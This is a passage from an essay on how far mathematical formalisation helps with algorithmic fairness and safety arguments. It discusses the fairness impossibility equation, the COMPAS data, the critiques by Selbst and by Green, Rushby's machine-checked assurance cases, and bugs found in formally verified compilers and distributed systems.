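- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people flagged among those who don't reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people not flagged among those who do reoffend.

The equation follows from counting people in a group of size N:

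1. pN people reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups. If half of the first group reoffend, the tool's false positive rate in that group is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If a fifth of the second group reoffend, the rate there is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. People who will not reoffend are then four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

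A developer can move this inequality around but can't remove it:

| What the tool equalises | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPV (0.80) and FNR (0.20) | FPR 0.20 | FPR 0.05 |
| PPV (0.80) and FPR (0.05) | FNR 0.80 | FNR 0.20 |
| FPR (0.10) and FNR (0.20) | PPV 0.89 | PPV 0.67 |

In the second row, the tool misses four out of five people in the first group who go on to reoffend. In the third, the high-risk label is wrong for one in nine of the people who receive it in the first group and one in three in the second. The only ways to avoid this trade-off are equal base rates or a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, which has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

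In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the two groups had equal positive predictive values and false negative rates, the equation would give a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica's ratio was 1.9, partly because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

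The best example of a gain from formalisation is a three-line algebraic proof that two reasonable-sounding requirements conflict. One is that a high-risk label should mean the same for everyone. The other is that people who won't reoffend should all run the same risk of being labelled high-risk. Nothing in the English wording of these requirements suggests that they conflict.

The discovery was partly a rediscovery, though. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that researchers on educational and employment tests had proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and shown that they cannot all hold at once. Forty years later, people were arguing about COMPAS without reference to this work.

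### How much the conflict matters in practice

The equation also shows when the conflict is small. If the base rates are 0.45 and 0.40, with the same PPV and FNR as before, the false positive rates are 0.16 and 0.13, a gap of three percentage points that many people would tolerate.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) tested this idea on five real datasets and found that large sets of models satisfied three fairness criteria at once when each criterion was allowed a small margin of error. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets with similar results. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues separately that the theorems mostly show conflicts between criteria that were already problematic. The theorems are mathematically correct, but they support a much weaker claim than "fairness is impossible".

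Matsui Smola and Smola's own theorem is about checklists of fairness criteria. Many such criteria compare an average between two groups, such as the average score or the share of applicants approved. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if a model satisfies every criterion on a finite list of this kind, but the data for the two groups differ at all, the model violates some further criterion. For example, a bank might give every man a score of 0.5, half the women 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average scores are equal, so a check on averages passes, but half the women and none of the men score above 0.7. If the bank also checks the share scoring above 0.7 and makes it equal, any remaining difference between the groups will violate another criterion.

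The theorem refutes the argument "our model passed the checklist, so it is fair". It is a weaker objection to the checklist itself, because the violated criterion may be one that nobody cares about, such as a comparison of how many men and women have an even house number. Sceptics of formal fairness start from the premise that mathematics cannot decide which differences matter.

### The formalism trap

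Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a "formalism trap", in which people treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept. They argue that this goes wrong for fairness because mathematics can't choose between conflicting definitions, and because perhaps no mathematical definition is a valid description of fairness at all.

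The choice depends on the setting. An employer who screens CVs by computer may not mind letting some weak candidates through, because an interview follows, while a wrongly rejected candidate is eliminated. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone locked up, so equal false positive rates may matter most.

Their second reason is that fairness is partly about procedure. An employer may fire someone for a lawful reason but not because of their race. The outcome is the same either way, so a formula that compares only outcomes can't tell the two cases apart. Under American hiring law, the four-fifths rule is likewise only the start of an inquiry. The employer may then argue that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant may reply that an equally effective and less discriminatory test exists. Software that checks only the rule's 80 per cent threshold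 implements just the first of these steps.

People also argue in legislatures, courts and public campaigns about what fairness should mean, and the accepted meaning changes. A developer who writes one definition into code takes a side, often without telling anyone.

A correct guarantee about a tool may not hold for the decisions people make with it. Suppose a risk tool recommends detention for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 30 per cent of white defendants. If judges reject a sixth of the recommendations against Black defendants and half of those against white defendants, courts detain 25 per cent of Black defendants and 15 per cent of white defendants. The tool still recommends detention at equal rates, as its developer proved. Selbst and colleagues recommend defining the system to include some of the people who use it.

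These objections are strong against using a formula as a complete definition of fairness, but weaker against using one as evidence. A ten-point gap in detention rates is worth knowing about however one defines fairness. Selbst and colleagues say that avoiding the trap need not mean rejecting mathematics. They advise asking whose problem a definition solves and who had no say in choosing it. They fear that designers will agree among themselves that fairness is mathematical and then declare any system with a fairness formula fair.

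### Green's critique and the defenders' reply

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) objects to what he calls formal algorithmic fairness, which examines a single decision and ignores how people came to face that decision and what happens to them afterwards.

Green's strongest example is a risk tool that makes no mistakes. If it labelled 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants with the Broward County base rates, it would flag 510 of the Black defendants and 390 of the white defendants. Every flag would be right, so the tool would satisfy both ProPublica's criterion and its opponents'. Courts that detained everyone flagged would still jail 120 more Black defendants than white. Green argues that this would punish Black communities for conditions that past and present discrimination created, while looking perfectly fair.

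He proposes two kinds of reform. One reduces the social inequalities that make the base rates differ. The other lowers the stakes of the decision, for example by no longer using predictions to jail people before trial. He rejects the argument that formal methods at least clarify the trade-offs. He says they do so only for someone who has already accepted that the court must choose whom to detain.

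That criticism applies to much fairness research, but less clearly to the equation. The equation includes the base rate p, and the conflict disappears when p is the same for both groups, which is what Green's first reform aims to achieve. To explain why p differs, a reader has to look beyond the courtroom. The equation doesn't provide that explanation or a reason to look for it.

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, defend formalisation while accepting much of this critique. They argue that a vague standard such as "the best interests of the child" hides choices that anyone building a formal model has to make openly. In pretrial decisions, the law is concerned with defendants who might flee or hurt someone. Many risk tools instead predict whether a defendant will miss any court appointment, often because of a lack of transport or a mistake about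 the date. Critics can challenge the prediction target once it is explicit. More than a hundred civil rights organisations have opposed the tools in their current form or raised serious concerns about them.

Another of their examples is about subsidies for households at risk of a financial crisis. Officials could reasonably aim to minimise the expected number of households in crisis, or to help the household in most danger. If a subsidy would cut one family's risk from 0.9 to 0.85 and another's from 0.3 to 0.05, subsidising the second family would prevent more crises on average, but the first family is in more danger. Officials who agreed to "help those in need" might never notice that they disagreed about which family to help.

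Abebe and colleagues also value the impossibility result as a rebuttal. It applies to every way of assigning risk scores, including human judgement, so no company can promise to escape it with a better algorithm. A critic who found a flaw in one product could not have shown this. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, add that the ambiguity of human decisions makes discrimination hard to detect, and that an algorithm can make it easier to examine if the law requires suitable safeguards. (Kleinberg is an author of both defences and of one of the impossibility theorems.)

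The defenders of formalisation concede that exposing choices only creates an opportunity to challenge them. A company can still make all these choices in private. Values that are hard to quantify tend to drop out of the model, and measures become targets. Abebe and colleagues mention employers who enforce the four-fifths rule strictly while neglecting other kinds of discrimination. Formalisation therefore seems to reveal conflicts reliably to people who can see the formula and have the power to object to it, but for everyone else it may only move the decision to where they can't influence it.

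### Errors in safety arguments

There is much less evidence that formalisation helps people find errors in long safety arguments. In his 2015 paper, Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety or security arguments. He selected 72 candidates by title and abstract, then kept 20 after reading the full texts. Six of the 20 claimed or implied that machine checking would justify greater confidence in an argument's conclusion. None of the 20 gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even that the problem it addressed was common. Graydon did the selection alone and read only the first 60 results of the largest searches, so he may have missed some papers, but he would probably have found any well-known body of evidence.

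He also showed how little a valid proof can mean. He gave the programming language Prolog roughly these premises:

- The Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is next to a river.
- If a thing belongs to a kind, and that kind is next to something, then so is the thing.

Prolog correctly derived from its premises that the Desert Bank is next to a river, but "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the side of a river in the second. Separate symbols for the two meanings would block the proof, but a person has to notice the ambiguity first. The word "fair" can cause the same mistake. A developer could prove that a loan model is fair in the sense of the switching rule, add the premise that fair models are lawful, and derive that the loan model is lawful.

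The practical value of formalisation depends on which errors real arguments contain. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers read three published safety cases. These covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Switzerland, and managing European airspace as a whole. The reviewers agreed on 45 instances of faulty reasoning, of seven kinds. Graydon examined all seven kinds and concluded that none is strictly a formal fallacy, meaning one that can be detected from the pattern of the symbols alone.

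| Fallacy | Instances | Why a proof checker can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author can state the bad inference as a rule |
| Misleading language | 10 | The ambiguity is in the words that define the symbols |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The checker has no list of the evidence that should exist |
| Red herring | 5 | The author can add a rule that makes an irrelevant fact count |
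| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The checker can't tell whether a list covers every real case |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The author can assert a premise that the evidence doesn't support |
| Assuming that the whole is like its parts | 2 | The checker has no knowledge of how the parts interact |

The last row came from the airspace case, where the argument for the safety of the whole airspace was that each region was safe. This argument left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region.

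Fifteen of the 16 "wrong reasons" repeated a single inference, so the reviewers found about 31 different mistakes. The study shows that informal errors are common, but its sample is too small and selective to show that formal ones are rare. Greenwell and colleagues chose three of eight public safety cases because outsiders could follow them, and two of the three were preliminary. Even if the three had been a random sample, finding no formal fallacy in them would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with formal fallacies in up to 63 per cent of all safety cases.

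### Rushby's case for machine checking

In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) draws the opposite lesson from the same study. The two reviewers often flagged different flaws. In the case about vertical separation, one reported 15 and the other 18, but only four were the same. Part of the disagreement is superficial, because one reviewer stopped recording the repeated inference after a few instances. A real assurance case can run to thousands of pages, and Rushby doubts that people can check the logic of a case that long.

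He divides doubts into two kinds. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and a proof checker can almost eliminate it. Epistemic doubt is about whether the premises are true and complete, which only people can judge. If a machine checks the logic, reviewers have more time to judge the premises.

Rushby illustrates this with a short textbook argument about a control system with three hazards. The evidence is formal verification for the first hazard and an analysis of how likely failures are for the other two. A final paragraph says that the developers built the two protection systems to suitable standards of rigour. When Rushby translated the argument into logic, he found that this paragraph was not connected to the rest, so he had to add a rule that makes the standards count as support for the claims about the hazards.

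He then gave each doubtful premise a switch, so that a reviewer can turn it off and see what happens to the proof:

1. A reviewer worries that the second and third hazards might occur together, so the developers add this as a fourth hazard. They claim that handling the two hazards separately is enough to handle both at once.
2. The reviewer doubts this and switches the claim off. The proof of safety fails.
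3. The developers add evidence from a similar system already in use, and the proof succeeds again.
4. The reviewer doubts that the systems are similar enough and switches this off too. The proof fails again.
5. The two sides agree that each piece of evidence has weaknesses but that both can't be wrong at once. With that as a new premise, the proof succeeds.

The exchange shows the method at its best, because everyone can see which premise the conclusion depends on at each stage. The method's limit shows in the fifth step, where safety rests on the untested assumption that two weak pieces of evidence never fail together. The checker accepts this new premise just as it would any other. Butler and Finelli's warning about programs that fail on the same difficult inputs applies to this assumption as well.

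The disconnected paragraph is an error that formalisation exposed, but Rushby noticed it while translating, before he ran any checker. A careful reviewer might also have found it without formal logic, and it is hard to tell how much the logic helped without a comparison. Rushby's proposal was the only one in Graydon's survey to present such benefits as something to test.

Graydon sketched experiments that would test them. Two groups could review the same argument, one looking only for informal fallacies and the other for formal ones as well, to show how much time automated checking would save and how many formal fallacies people miss. Researchers could also time volunteers as they translate arguments into logic, or have volunteers fill in standard argument templates with and without a checking tool. A further experiment would compare how well assessors agree on whether the evidence is sufficient.

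Nobody seems to have published results from any of these since, although each needs little more than volunteers and a few sample arguments. Some researchers have worked on the informal errors instead. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose using software to help find the faulty reasoning that reviewers now look for by hand, at considerable expense.

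### Bugs in verified software

The evidence is better for software, because testers can run a verified program and see whether it fails. Yang, Chen and colleagues did this for compilers, which translate source code into machine code, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

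One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. Yang, Chen and colleagues found a few bugs in it, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. By early 2011, the latest version was the only compiler they tested that had not produced wrong code, despite about six years of processor time spent trying to make it do so. The other compilers went through the same tests, so this is strong evidence that the proof prevented errors.

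The result for distributed systems, in which several computers have to stay consistent with one another, is more mixed. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three formally verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

- Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the file system.
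- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the tools that carried out the verification.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems, but none in the protocols that keep the computers consistent, which are known to be hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs. They also analysed known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found that some were in the protocols, which suggests that the proofs prevented such errors. As with CompCert, the proofs held for what they covered, and the errors were in their assumptions. The researchers built a toolkit to test the boundary between what was proved and what was assumed, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

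Reports about AI-written proofs, such as *The Prover Is the Judge*, describe the same pattern. But these reports come from the software's builders, so an outside count like the one from 2017 would be stronger evidence. Baluta's finding about rounding is a close parallel for neural networks, because the earlier proofs assumed exact arithmetic.

A proof about an AI system used on people depends on many more assumptions than a proof about a compiler. A C compiler has a detailed written standard, and the proof has to assume little else. A proof about a loan classifier assumes that the application data are accurate, that next year's applicants resemble last year's and that staff follow the decisions. CompCert's record is therefore encouraging for narrow components but provides little evidence about lending.

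### When mathematics impresses more than it explains

Readers may also trust a formal description more than they should. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts. He had added a sentence to one, chosen at random, that mentioned a mathematical model and gave an equation. The equation came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation higher. The effect came from participants with degrees in fields such as the humanities and social sciences, while those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology showed no such preference.

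The experiment supports only the modest conclusion that readers who can't check the mathematics may still count it in a paper's favour. The equation itself may not have fooled them, because the sentence also told participants that the researchers had developed a model. Those who couldn't judge the equation may have assumed that the researchers had done extra work and given them credit for it. That would be a reasonable assumption, although it was wrong. The participants were also rating short abstracts with nothing at stake, whereas a regulator has time to consult an expert.

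People who can check the mathematics can be misled too. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticise "mathiness", meaning mathematics that obscures or impresses instead of clarifying. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It included a theorem about a simpler class of problems that excludes neural networks, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam remained popular because it works well in practice, so its popularity can't have depended much on the theorem. The paper would presumably still earn the 2021 survey's point for a formal description. However, Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to make a case and did not measure how common the problem is.

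The risk is greater outside research. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that tells a judge about its algorithm, "we have mathematically proven it is fair". The algorithm satisfies one of the three main definitions of fairness, so the statement is true in a sense. A judge who has never heard of the other two has no reason to ask which one the company means. The primer also suggests that handing the question to ethicists would probably not help, since they are unlikely to follow the definitions.

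A plain sentence would solve much of this problem. A judge who reads "men and women who would repay their loans are equally likely to get one" could ask about the people who wouldn't repay.

### Readers who can't follow the symbols

Many people who use a safety argument can't read formal logic. An operations manager who can't read it may change a procedure the argument depends on without realising it. Graydon points out that formalisation could make a system less safe if such misunderstandings cause more errors than the proof checker catches.

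Several teams whose proposals he surveyed acknowledge the difficulty. One generated safety arguments automatically from proofs and found that a direct conversion contained far too much detail. Another, which wrote its claims in temporal logic, noted that the aim is to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in that logic. A third reported that some industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal part.

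Rushby's answer is that readers don't need to read the logic if they can experiment with it. A reviewer who switches off a premise and sees the proof fail has learned that the proof depends on that premise, without reading a formula. This could work well for tracing dependencies, but it helps less in deciding whether a premise is true, since that requires knowing what the symbols stand for in the real system. Graydon wanted someone to compare how quickly and how well people from different professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument, which would show how serious the difficulty is.

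The barrier is higher still for people subject to a decision. Selbst and colleagues observe that the people a technology affects usually have little say in how its makers define fairness. A defendant may need an expert witness to challenge a risk score even when its definition of fairness is public and exact. Developers can publish a plain-language version alongside the formal one, but then someone has to check after every change to the system that the two still agree.
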